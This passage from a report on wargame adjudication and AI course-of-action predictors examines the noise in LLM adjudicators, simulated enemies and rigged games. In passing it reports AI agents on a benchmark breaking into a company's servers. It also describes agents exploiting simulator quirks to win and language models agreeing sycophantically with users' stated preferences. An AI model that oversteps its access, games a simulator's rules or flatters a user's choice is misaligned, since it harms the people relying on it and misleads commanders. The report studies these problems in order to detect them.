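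The second part of the remedy depends on the hypothesis that people's beliefs carry over from a game to real life better than their decisions do. Downes-Martin cites psychological research showing that beliefs resist contrary evidence, but that doesn't establish that beliefs expressed in a game predict conduct in a war. He may also overestimate how reliably ordinary combat can be adjudicated. Lanchester's equations fitted the records of the Ardennes and Kursk poorly, so an adjudicator who relies on a formula for tank losses may also be deciding how the world works.

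The first part applies to AI with little change. In a text-only predictor, the model both plays Red and rules on the results, so it has even more control than the umpires Downes-Martin had in mind. Asking it for reasons can be useful, as it was in the staff college trial of two courses of action. But a model can write a sensible reason for almost any ruling, including the opposite of the one it gave, so its reasons need checking against its behaviour on other cases.

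### Hand waves and hidden rules

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a report from the research organisation CNA, lists ways in which games fail. In an appendix, Rubel describes the "hand wave", in which umpires let something happen that breaks the rules or the laws of physics because they are not looking at the details. For example, they might skip the supply calculations, or let a Marine brigade meet its equipment at sea when nobody has shown that this is possible. Rubel accepts some hand waves, such as those in a game about weapons that don't yet exist, provided that someone keeps track of the assumptions. Otherwise they pass unnoticed into the final report, whose senior readers usually can't detect them. Umpires can prevent this by writing down the major assumptions behind each ruling.

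Donovan's plan at the Army War College, which ignored resource limits, contained the same kind of error. A language model can easily make this error because it can write that a battalion refuels even when there is no fuel.

Fixed rules can hide bad assumptions too. Rubel once used a RAND computer model to rule on moves in a large student game, and the Blue air commanders kept complaining about the results. The staff investigated and found that the program rated Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effective at night. Someone had apparently written that rule before aircraft had infrared imaging and pilots had night-vision goggles, and nobody had corrected it in later updates.

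Adjudicators can also have an interest in the result, and umpires' rulings in Japan's games before Midway and in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 are still notorious. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommended that adjudicators follow written rules that the sponsor approves in advance, that sponsors and other interested parties not adjudicate, and that an independent board review the adjudication. For a COA predictor, this would mean that someone other than the company selling it should also examine its rulings.

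### One die roll under two adjudicators

Daniel Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much the method of adjudication affects an AI's rulings, which nobody had done until recently. (He is not Joshua Epstein, the combat modeller who forecast Gulf War casualties.) The study used an exercise run by the Long Game Project, a consultancy Daniel Epstein founded. The exercise concerned an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into servers belonging to the company Hugging Face. In each game, seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, took 42 actions over six turns. The study covered nine games, or 378 actions in all.

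Each action came with the player's claim about its chance of success and a list of points for and against. The adjudicator turned these into a difficulty and a modifier. A 20-sided die then decided the matter, and the action succeeded if the roll plus the modifier reached the difficulty. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls from the original games and changed only the adjudicator, using four methods:

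- Under the rigid method, a rulebook calculated the difficulty from the player's claimed odds and the modifier mainly from the number of points for and against.
- Under the semi-rigid method, a language model started from the rulebook's figures and could adjust them, giving its reasons.
- Under the free method, a language model set the difficulty itself and treated the player's odds as just another claim.
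- On the panel, four models from different developers each ruled freely, and the median of their odds counted.

The rulebook's formula for the difficulty was

difficulty = (100 − claimed percentage) / 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number

In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success, and the die shows 10. The formula gives a difficulty of 9 and the rules add 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, sets the difficulty at 12 and adds no modifier, so the same roll fails.

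The two rulings differ by more than the single result suggests. Under the rulebook, a roll of 7 or more succeeds, which is a 70 per cent chance. Gemini requires 12 or more, a 45 per cent chance. The outcome changes only if the die lands on 7 to 11, which happens a quarter of the time. On any other roll, the two rulings give the same result despite the 25-point gap in their odds. Counting changed outcomes, as Epstein does, therefore understates how much adjudicators disagree about probabilities.

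### How often an adjudicator reversed itself

Epstein also ran two models a second time on the same actions and rolls. The share of outcomes that changed between runs is the adjudicator's noise floor, which is zero by design for a rulebook. The table gives the results for these models, the rulebook and the panel.

| Adjudicator | Successes out of 378 | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Noise floor |
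|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | – | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, semi-rigid | 258 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 279 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, free | 280 | 47 | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 251 | 44 | 13.5% |
| Panel of four models | 279 | 40 | Not measured |

A second run changed about 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when the models adjusted the rulebook's figures, and about 14 to 16 per cent, or more than 50 of the 378, when they ruled freely. A model that starts from a fixed number was always likely to vary less, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. The direction was still consistent, as Opus 5 was less stable under the free method in all nine games, and Gemini was less stable in six and equally stable under both methods in three.

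The noise floor also affects comparisons between models. When Epstein replaced Opus 5 with Gemini under the free method, 17.5 per cent of outcomes changed. Noise alone would make two equally good adjudicators disagree at about the average of their noise floors, here 14.7 per cent, which leaves 2.8 points for the change of model. Under the semi-rigid method the remainder was 3.3 points, and nine games are too few to be sure of either figure. A staff that switched supplier and saw one ruling in six reversed would probably blame the new model, although running the old one again might have reversed nearly as many.

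The panel is the clearest case of many outcomes being reversed while the total barely changes. It changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. Anyone who checked the panel for bias by comparing success rates, 72 per cent against 74, would have found almost no difference. In a river crossing, one adjudicator might rule that the boats land unseen but Red sinks the bridge, while another rules that Red spots the boats but misses the bridge. Each gives Blue one success and one failure, but only the second leaves Blue with a bridge.

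A commander would care most about whether such reversals change the conclusion. Epstein traced each of the exercise's four published findings to the rulings behind it. The finding that the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and all nine under the panel, while under semi-rigid Gemini it held in eight games on the first run and six on the second. Another finding, that a condition on releasing future agents was adopted, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every adjudicator's first run and in eight on one repeat. Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about the quality of the adjudicator. With only four findings, it is still a hypothesis that conclusions based on more rulings are more stable, and even 190 rulings would give little protection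 if the adjudicator's errors all favoured the same side.

In Mouat's method, disagreement within the panel is meant to flag doubtful rulings, but here it did not. The panel's rulings differed from the rulebook's 9 per cent of the time when the four models nearly agreed and 10.5 per cent of the time when they were far apart. This is a limited test, because a ruling that differs from the rulebook's may be the better one. The models could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 individual rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 56 per cent. This is consistent with Downes-Martin's worry that adjudicators of unfamiliar problems would be too confident to notice their own ignorance.

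### A steady ruling can be wrong

Epstein's experiment measured how much rulings changed but could not show which were right, because the exercise had no correct answers. He plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's decisions, which would at least allow a comparison with human rulings.

The rulebook is consistent, but it starts from the player's own claim. A player who claims 90 per cent gets a difficulty of 3, while one who claims 60 per cent for the same action gets 9, so players gain by exaggerating. The semi-rigid models followed the players' claims much more closely than the free ones did, and they may have been more stable partly because they followed those claims. This can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 5 departed from the rulebook's difficulty far more often than Gemini and was still steadier. Professional rigid adjudication avoids the problem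 by using tables whose data don't come from the players. A COA predictor that started from the planners' estimate of success would consistently reproduce their optimism.

The players in the experiment followed a fixed script, so Epstein could attribute each changed outcome to the adjudicator, but nobody reacted to a reversed ruling. In a real game, a bridge that sinks in the first turn changes every later move, so the final results could diverge much further, or the players could compensate. The experiment used only one exercise, about an investigation rather than a battle, and the wording of the actions recurred from game to game. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the first, so changes to the models may have added to the noise. Epstein's consultancy could also profit if more people adopted these methods. The large gap between semi-rigid and free rulings is probably real for these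 two models, but the exact percentages may not carry over to river crossings.

### What a predictor should log and publish

A predictor's rulings are much easier to examine if the model assigns a probability to each possible result and ordinary software then picks one using a recorded random number. Testers can then repeat Epstein's experiment on military cases, changing the adjudicator while keeping the random numbers the same. They can also check whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

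For each ruling, the log should contain the move as the planner wrote it, the information the adjudicator had, the odds, the random number, the result and the reason. It should also name any table or formula the adjudicator used and give the date of its data. That date would have shown that the figure for night flying was old. The log should also include every human correction, such as those the officers made in the staff college wargame.

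The log should record the final odds as well as their components, because different components can produce the same odds. In one of Epstein's cases, a model set a difficulty of 17 with a modifier of 9, and another set a difficulty of 11 with a modifier of 3. Both require a roll of 8 or more, a 65 per cent chance.

A noise floor for single rulings can also make a forecast seem steadier than it is. Suppose South succeeds only if four rulings all go Blue's way, and each has a 15 per cent chance of changing on a second run. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of the four changes is

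1 − 0.85⁴ = 0.48

With a noise floor of 3 per cent, it is about 11 per cent. Averaging many runs can reduce this noise, but the staff still needs to know how often the recommended plan changes when someone repeats the whole calculation.

Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI adjudicator should publish an "adjudication statement". The table adapts this statement to a COA predictor, with invented entries for the South crossing.

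| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Method, and how far the model may depart from the rules | A table gives artillery damage, and the model may shift the odds by up to 10 points if it states a reason |
| The adjudicator | Exact model version, settings, instructions and surrounding software |
| Noise floor | A second run changes 4 per cent of rulings, and reverses the order of North and South in one case out of 12 |
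| Effect of another adjudicator | A model from a different company changes 8 per cent of rulings |
| Rulings behind the recommendation | Three, all about the bridge |
| Human check | Two artillery officers, ruling blind on 40 cases, disagreed with the model on nine |

The entry about the three rulings may be the most useful to a commander because it shows what to check. An engineer and a gunner could review the three rulings in a few minutes, before the brigade commits to the South crossing.

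The statement should also specify how much of the forecast depends on the model's judgement. Ordinary software can calculate march times, fuel and ammunition, and Epstein recommends leaving to the model only what such software can't check. If the model controls 15 points of a 100-point score, replacing it can change a plan's score by no more than 15 points. That can't reverse the ranking when one plan scores 80 and the other 50, but when South scores 72 and North 68, the model's judgement can still determine which plan the staff recommends.

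## How realistic the simulated enemy is

An adjudicator can rule only on moves that somebody makes. If the simulated Red never sends its tanks to the South crossing, nobody works out their effect there, and the forecast for South comes out too high however good the rulings are. William McCarty Little of the US Navy wrote in 1912 that the power of wargames lay in having "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". The UK Ministry of Defence, which quotes him, thinks opposition may be the most important characteristic of a wargame. Yet according to Black and Darken (2024), of the Naval Postgraduate School, staffs analysing courses of action mostly assess friendly plans and pay very little attention to how an adversary might react.

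### What professional practice asks of Red

The people who play the enemy in a wargame are called a red cell. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes a red cell from a red team, which challenges its own side's plans and assumptions, but many writers use "red team" for both.

A red cell should be independent of Blue. The handbook advises keeping it apart from Blue's intelligence staff and decision makers, if possible in another building, so that it doesn't know what Blue intends. Red still has to know enough to play. The Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes a go-between who explains the plan to Red's players but holds back details that would skew the test. *Maximize Your Returns* notes that intelligence officers often play the enemy in American games. They probably know the adversary best, but they may also have written the estimate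 behind Blue's plan, in which case Red will confirm that estimate.

A predictor can easily fail this test, because one language model with one set of documents may play both sides. Huang and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this problem by not testing GLM-5's plans against GLM-5 as Red, since the model would have been evaluating itself. But their trained Red has information no real defender would have. As they define it, the record Red receives at each step contains every unit's exact position and remaining ammunition, apparently including Blue's.

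The red cell also needs to know the adversary's politics, economy, society, armed forces, laws and geography. According to the handbook, players should work out the adversary's attitude to the situation from its circumstances, beliefs, motives and values, and then derive its behaviour from that attitude. A commander who mainly wants to keep a force intact will fight differently from one who wants recognition. A line in a model's instructions is unlikely to produce such differences, since assigned personalities have had only weak effects in experiments.

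Red should also be free to adapt, but organisers sometimes restrict it. NATO lets them replace Red with scripted events, and the UK Ministry of Defence lets controllers adjust the level of threat. Both practices can be sensible in training, but a forecast made against a constrained Red applies only to an enemy with the same constraints, so the developer should publish those constraints.

Finally, Red needs protection from pressure to lose. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Some teams tried to guess what the sponsor wanted, and some were too weak to challenge Blue, perhaps for lack of resources. The board recommended "top cover", meaning support from senior people, which Paul Van Riper's Red force lacked in Millennium Challenge 2002. One successful example it gave was a US Navy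 programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The programme had stable funding and answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management. The same pressure could weaken a Red force played by software, because the people who set its strength have careers to protect.

### An enemy who thinks like Blue

Mirror imaging is the error of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. The handbook's example is Pearl Harbor. American decision makers knew from intelligence that Japan's leaders considered an attack risky and doubted they could win a long war. By American logic, Japan would therefore not attack. But Japan's leaders weighed the risks differently and expected the United States to accept the loss of its fleet and negotiate.

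Long practice reduces the problem but does not remove it. The US Naval War College gamed a war with Japan so often that, Admiral Chester Nimitz said in 1950, nothing in the real war came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz may have been generous, since he was speaking to the college. Still, the exception he named is telling, because American players would have been unlikely to choose for themselves a tactic in which pilots deliberately died.

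In an AI system, mirror imaging can come from the training data. Gerber (2026) warns in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that AI planning tools can encode biases from that data. Mirror imaging can also come from the scoring, because someone on Blue's side decides what earns a learning agent points. If that person deducts heavily for lost tanks, an agent that plays Red very well will still be careful with its tanks, even if the real commander would sacrifice them to hold a river.

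### Three enemies at one river

Some simulated enemies follow doctrine. At the Army's National Training Center, the opposing force uses an adversary's presumed tactics and equipment. Other simulated enemies play as well as possible. The Navy's submarine programme judged threats by physics and operational practicality, without considering cultural differences. A simulated enemy can also try to behave like the actual opponent, including its mistakes.

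These aims sometimes lead to the same move. In 1942 the Royal Navy set up a unit in which players worked out how a U-boat might best approach a convoy at night. They correctly concluded that submarines were slipping into the convoy and attacking from inside it. In the Marine Corps University game before the invasion of Ukraine, by contrast, Red's players chose better targets than the Russians did.

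The difference can change which river crossing looks better. As before, suppose the South crossing has an 80 per cent chance of success if Red's tanks stay at North and 30 per cent if they drive south. Suppose also that the North crossing has a 60 per cent chance if Red's tanks wait on the far bank and 50 per cent if Red shells the engineers repairing the bridge. Under Red's doctrine, commanders hold their tanks back until they are sure where the main crossing is. The actual commander is known to be cautious and follows doctrine four times in five.

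| Red | Chance of success at South | Chance of success at North |
|---|---|---|
| Follows doctrine | 80% | 60% |
| Plays as well as possible | 30% | 50% |
| Behaves like the actual commander | 70% | 58% |

South is better against two of these enemies and worse against the third, so a commander given a prediction of "70 per cent" also needs to know which Red the predictor simulated.

The second row also assumes that Red knows where Blue is crossing. If Red plays just as well but spots the boats at South only half the time, South's chance rises to 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55 per cent. Red already watches the North bridge, so North stays at 50 per cent, and South is ahead again. Giving Red information it wouldn't have can therefore reverse a recommendation, even though doing so looks cautious.

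The right Red depends on the claim being made. A staff that wants to know how badly a plan could go should use the strongest Red available. Predicting what will probably happen requires a Red that represents the actual opponent, which is much harder. The UK Ministry of Defence cites some evidence that role play predicts decisions in conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does, which is a reason to doubt that the most realistic opponent is one who always finds the best move.

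### The best reply Red can find

Playing as well as possible can at least be turned into a measurement. A plan's guaranteed value is its score against the reply that hurts it most:

value of plan = lowest score over all of Red's possible replies

A tester cannot try every Red reply to a plan, so they try some number *k* and keep the plan's lowest score. If the scores are accurate, trying more replies can lower this score but never raise it. The lowest score found is therefore an upper limit on the plan's true worst-case score, and a developer can make a plan look robust by having Red try only a few replies.

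Suppose one in twenty of the replies that a program might generate would wreck the South crossing. If it draws eight at random, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

so the test misses the danger about two times in three. Red needs 59 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Even a large number proves little if the replies are all alike, since a thousand ways of keeping the tanks at North will never include driving south. Black and Darken quote the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would not occur to them. They hope that AI opponents, which don't share officers' training, could overcome this limit.

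Chance causes the opposite error. Suppose 16 replies are equally good, each leaves Blue a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the tester plays each one ten times. It is slightly more likely than not that Blue will win four or fewer games against at least one of them, and the tester will then wrongly report that reply as devastating. The tester can avoid this by finding the worst reply for Blue in one set of runs and measuring it in a fresh set.

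Huang and colleagues' results show that a more sophisticated Red isn't always stronger. In their six published comparisons, the language model GLM-5 never stopped more attacks than the basic opponent did. *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (Turn Zero, 2026), by an Australian wargamer, reports that language models can now play a "decent (not perfect)" red cell, and that organisers can run a scenario thousands of times while varying what Red does. Both accounts can be true, because a Red can make sensible moves and still miss the damaging ones. It is safer to test each plan against several kinds of Red and report the plan's worst result.

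### What COA-Bench measures

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, made Red's search effort an explicit variable. Their benchmark, COA-Bench, contains 50 invented scenarios built from five templates, which range from suppressing air defences to evacuating civilians. Blue's plan in each scenario stays fixed. Red draws a number of candidate plans at random and keeps the one with the highest quality score, which is

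quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

A second formula compares the two sides:

Blue's advantage = (Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) / 4

A value of .5 means that the plans are equally good. The table gives the average over the 50 scenarios.

| Replies Red may try | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's advantage | .516 | .498 | .490 | .485 | .479 |

On the advantage score, Blue's plans are slightly better than Red's on average with one reply and slightly worse with two. Vidra and colleagues also ran a simple battle calculation in the style of Lanchester's equations, in which Blue won 46 of 50 scenarios (92%) with one reply and 41 (82%) with eight. A staff that saw only the advantage score would think the sides evenly matched, but if it saw only the win rate it would expect Blue to win easily.

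The scenarios and scores in COA-Bench are synthetic, and the researchers tested no language models, only simple programs that sample at random. More importantly, Red's choice doesn't depend on what Blue is doing. Blue's quality is already fixed when Red chooses, so the reply that most reduces Blue's advantage is always the one with the highest quality of its own. At the river, Red would pick the same move from its list whether Blue's boats were at South or its engineers were at North. Drawing more random scores and keeping the highest would produce the same falling numbers. COA-Bench illustrates why *k* belongs in the report, but it doesn't show how far a real predictor's forecasts would fall against a Red that looks for the weak point in a particular plan.

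Another of its results shows how unequal search effort can distort a comparison. In one version, five software agents each propose a Blue plan, other agents attack the proposals, and the system revises the best two. Blue's advantage was .509, which the researchers compare with .485 for the fixed plans. But Red had four replies to each proposal in this version and eight to each fixed plan. With Red also limited to four replies, the fixed plans scored .490, so about a fifth of the apparent gain may come from Red having fewer replies. The win rate was .820 in both cases.

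Vidra and colleagues also report a fault in their own software. A setting meant to change how the scenario was described had no effect on the plans, so their first test of its influence measured an effect of exactly zero. They found the fault because the program recorded its settings, plans and scores separately. A tester could check any simulated Red in a similar way by changing Blue's plan completely. If Red's moves stay the same, Red is not reacting to Blue.

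### Winning by the simulator's rules

A program that searches extensively for a winning move may find one that works only inside the simulator. In 1981 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction wargame in which players spend an imaginary budget on warships. Eurisko's design used many slow, heavily armed ships, and Lenat won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again. One of the 1982 fleet's tactics was to destroy its own damaged ships, because under the rules damaged ships reduced the whole fleet's agility. Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first victory.

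Those moves were all legal, and the game's designers learned something about their rules. But an admiral who copied the tactic would kill his own crews for no real advantage, because it worked only under the game's rules. Military simulators have similar flaws. In Huang and colleagues' simulator, a missile can hit a target at its maximum range but never one a metre beyond it. An agent could learn to keep aircraft just outside that range, where the simulator treats them as perfectly safe. If Blue's planner finds such a trick, the forecast will be too high, and if Red finds it, a sound plan may look hopeless. Testers can look for this by changing the maximum range slightly, replaying the decisive moves in a different simulator, and asking a pilot or gunner whether those moves would work.

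When a strong agent beats a plan with a move that passes these checks, it has found a real weakness, but the enemy might not find the same move or choose to make it. Black and Darken, who develop such agents, describe winning games as only the first step towards giving planners useful insight. The enemy's likely move may be closer to the best one if adversaries plan with similar software. Black and Darken report that China's Mozi system, which imitates a commercial wargame that the United States and many NATO partners use, also serves to train AI agents.

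*Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a US Marine Corps online contest that sets people against an AI opponent in scenarios involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. It is played on Command Professional Edition, a commercial simulation. The AI comes from the company Strategy Robot. According to the Marine Corps, it uses computational game theory and adjusts its strategy during play instead of following a script. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply, and players get a language model that helps them review their games. The organisers scheduled play from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so final results are months away.

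If the AI wins most of its games, it plays this simulation better than these volunteers do. That would make it useful for attacking Blue's plans, but it would be weak evidence that the AI fights like any particular navy. The organisers could learn more by letting the same people play against it repeatedly, since a person who finds a weakness will keep exploiting it. They could also have experts check whether the AI's winning moves depend on quirks of the software.

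### Testing the simulated Red

Specialists on the adversary can each read pairs of anonymous game records, one from the predictor's Red and one from Blue's own officers fighting as they normally would, and say which is meant to be the adversary. Someone should first rewrite all the records in the same format so that the prose doesn't reveal which came from the software. A specialist who guesses on 20 pairs will get about ten right, and will get 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If specialists do no better than guessing, the predictor's Red is probably a mirror image of Blue. Passing the test establishes only face validity, because specialists can be wrong about what an adversary would do, as American specialists in 1941 might well have been if shown a Red that attacked Pearl Harbor.

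Comparing the predictor's answers with the adversary's recorded choices is a stronger test. The tester gives the predictor what the enemy commander knew at the time, asks for a probability for each option, and scores the answer against what the commander did. The predictor should do better than a simple rule such as "Red follows its doctrine". This test has the same difficulties as any test on past events. The model's training data may include the battle, and few commanders leave records of enough decisions to measure accuracy reliably. Exercises in which foreign officers play their own forces could supply more cases, although the officers have reasons to hide how they would really fight.

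Human red teams should look for the strongest attack on the plan that the predictor recommends. Suppose the predictor's simulated enemy, Red, searches a hundred replies to the recommended plan, South, and leaves it with a 70 per cent chance of success. If three officers then find a reply in an afternoon that cuts this to 45 per cent in the same simulator, the 25-point difference measures how much the software's search missed. The officers should spend equally long on the alternative plan, North, since otherwise South may fall behind only because it was attacked more. They could attack each plan once knowing the full order and once knowing only what Red's scouts could see. They should report to someone other than the developer or the planners who chose South.

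The attackers should also be free to question assumptions that both sides of the simulation share. Gerber points out that a plan can do well in a wargame even if its assumptions about allies, supplies or politics are false. In 2013, Gerber's red team at US Central Command challenged two such assumptions, that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no procedure for including them in the plans. At the river, the equivalent might be a bridging company that is on the staff's list but has lent half its boats to another brigade. Even a well-played simulated Red would not reveal that shortage.

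## How games and predictions are rigged

When a red team discovers a shortage of boats, people who want the plan to work may ignore the finding, persuade the umpire that it doesn't count, or leave it out of the report. Downes-Martin and colleagues concluded that every phase of a wargame is open to such deception. Because the people responsible may mean well, rigging can be hard to tell from reasonable correction, as two famous cases show.

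### The carriers at Midway

From 1 to 4 May 1942, Japanese commanders aboard the battleship Yamato used a wargame to rehearse their attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, ran the game and was its chief umpire. In the game, bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire named Okumiya threw dice and got nine hits, which sank the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki cut the nine hits to three, so only Kaga sank, and Kaga later reappeared in a game about New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle that June, American aircraft destroyed both ships.

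Rubel thinks the umpires were "perfectly justified" in overturning a freak result, even though it looks as if an officer was refusing bad news. In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the curator Rob Doane points out that the bombers in the game flew from land. In the battle, B-17s from Midway made almost the same attack, dropped dozens of bombs from high altitude, and hit nothing. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage.

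The evidence for the story is also thin. No records of the game survive, and what we know comes from a book that the naval airman Fuchida Mitsuo co-wrote in 1951. Historians have found several errors in it, such as Fuchida's claim that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the American dive bombers arrived. Official records show they were still in their hangars. According to the hobby blog post *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), Fuchida's co-author was Okumiya, who threw the dice, although Doane treats Fuchida as the only witness. The book would then be a single account by two witnesses, both of whom had reason to blame Ugaki.

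A more dramatic version appears in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, an official American history. In it, the officer playing the Americans made the move that the real American admiral later made, and an umpire ruled it "impossible". The blog post recommends discounting this version, which it traces to a 1946 pamphlet that gives the story second-hand and without a source.

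Rubel's more serious criticism is that the planners seem to have ignored someone at the game who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones. The plan depended on surprise, and they had no time to write another. Here too Rubel's source is Fuchida's book. According to the blog post, however, the games led to an order to keep half the torpedo bombers armed against ships. The post also describes a second set of games on 25 May, in which the American carriers came out and Japan had one carrier sunk and two damaged. Apparently those losses stood, but nobody changed the plan because of them.

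Ugaki's ruling on the bombers was probably sound. Fuchida and Okumiya make the broader charge that the corrections always favoured Japan. That would make the game biased even if every overturned result was improbable, because improbable results would have been overturned only when they favoured the Americans.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The evidence on the second case is much better. In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an experiment that combined more than 13,500 troops with computer-simulated forces to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played a rogue commander in a scenario set in the Gulf in 2007. According to The Spokesman-Review, General Buck Kernan, who oversaw the event, publicly described it as "free play" in which Van Riper had a chance to win.

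Blue moved ships into the Gulf and issued an ultimatum, and Van Riper decided to strike first. Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes (National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper described what followed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report the government partly declassified in 2024. A retired naval officer assessed the hits and counted major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that they had worked out how many ships Blue needed to continue and set the losses to fit. The naval officer removed the hits from air-launched missiles after learning that a fault in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting them down,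 which lowered the officer's total by one ship.

The controllers then restricted Red further. They had already barred it from starting significant attacks at night, and by 29 July the night rules let Blue, but not Red, begin ground combat. From that day the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to Red's forces. These included orders for Red's air defences to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that failed, the controllers planned to turn the defences off. On 5 August, when Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also could not find Red's commander, so the controllers supplied his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

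Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment's design, answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The live troops had transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so the landings had to go ahead whether or not Blue had won its earlier battles. The fleet's defeat was partly artificial, because the real ships had to use sea lanes near the coast and the software moved the simulated fleet to match. The Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they kept firing at commercial traffic.

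These are good reasons for restoring the ships, and they also make Red's victory weak evidence of what would happen to a real fleet. But they don't make the later battles good evidence for the concept. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance, but acknowledged that the organisers had forced a risky raid because they wanted to see how Blue planned it, not whether it succeeded. The two generals and Van Riper agree on many of the facts but disagree about what anyone could still learn from the exercise.

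The exercise still produced some useful findings. Rubel notes that players who use real communications in a game are actually exercising command and control, so analysts can treat that part as experimental data. Kernan reported that Blue's commander stayed in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft, and lost touch for only about 15 minutes. Refloating the fleet doesn't affect that finding. Cash also thought the surprise attack revealed a failure in Blue's new intelligence process, and Kernan said that two of the four main concepts were not ready. These criticisms are hard to reconcile with a simple plot to declare success. But the exercise could support a claim that the concept would defeat an enemy only if the enemy was able to win, and by Van Riper's account Blue's opponent could not win after 29 July.

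### Six places to fix a result

The cases involve more than umpires' rulings. A COA predictor has a counterpart for each point at which somebody could have influenced the games.

| Point | In the games | In a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Millennium Challenge's analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, with no mention of rejecting it | A prompt asks how South will succeed, not whether it will |
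| The scenario | Blue's first forces reached the Gulf before play began, so Red could not attack them on the way | The input lists full Blue stocks or leaves out Red's drones |
| The enemy's moves | Controllers refused Red's chemical weapons | Red follows a script or tries only a few replies |
| The rulings | Ugaki cut nine hits to three | Staff correct the losses by hand, or choose the score's weights after seeing the results |
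| The runs reported | Controllers restored the fleet and carried on | The developer shows the best of several runs, prompts or models |
| The summary | Joint Forces Command called the event its most realistic assessment of the concepts to date | A language model's summary omits the failed runs |

A score's weights are easy to overlook because they look technical. In the staff's game of the two crossings, North got two battalions across and lost twelve vehicles, while South got one across and lost none. Suppose a plan earns 10 points for each battalion across and loses *w* points for each vehicle lost. North then scores 20 − 12*w* and South scores 10. North wins by 10.4 to 10 if *w* is 0.8, and loses by 9.2 to 10 if *w* is 0.9. Both weights are defensible, so anyone who sets *w* after seeing the losses can pick the winner without changing any prediction.

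Pressure from the sponsor can affect all six points even if no one gives an order. Rubel observes that even honest, talented contractors have a reason to tell sponsors what they want to hear when they hope for more work. A company that sells a predictor has the same incentive if its customer is the staff whose plans the predictor scores.

### A model that agrees with its user

Language models can also bias a prediction, because they tend to shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe. Researchers call this sycophancy. One cause is training on human preferences, since people tend to favour answers that match their beliefs. *PARROT* (2025) cites an estimate that such a match raises an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6 per cent. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a 2025 experiment found that a simple statement of opinion led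 models to agree with wrong beliefs an average of 63.7 per cent of the time across seven model families. People in another experiment trusted the more sycophantic models more and thought them less biased, so a staff relying on its own impressions is unlikely to notice the problem.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. Both options were always defensible, so any change in the answer came from the wording. When users said they had settled on an option before asking whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models resist a leading "right?" at the end of a sentence, but they still agree more when the user states a preference. The effect could be much smaller on a probability calculated from maps and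 manuals than on these yes-or-no answers about everyday choices, but a question such as "The commander has settled on South. Is it the better crossing?" has the same form as the questions that raised agreement.

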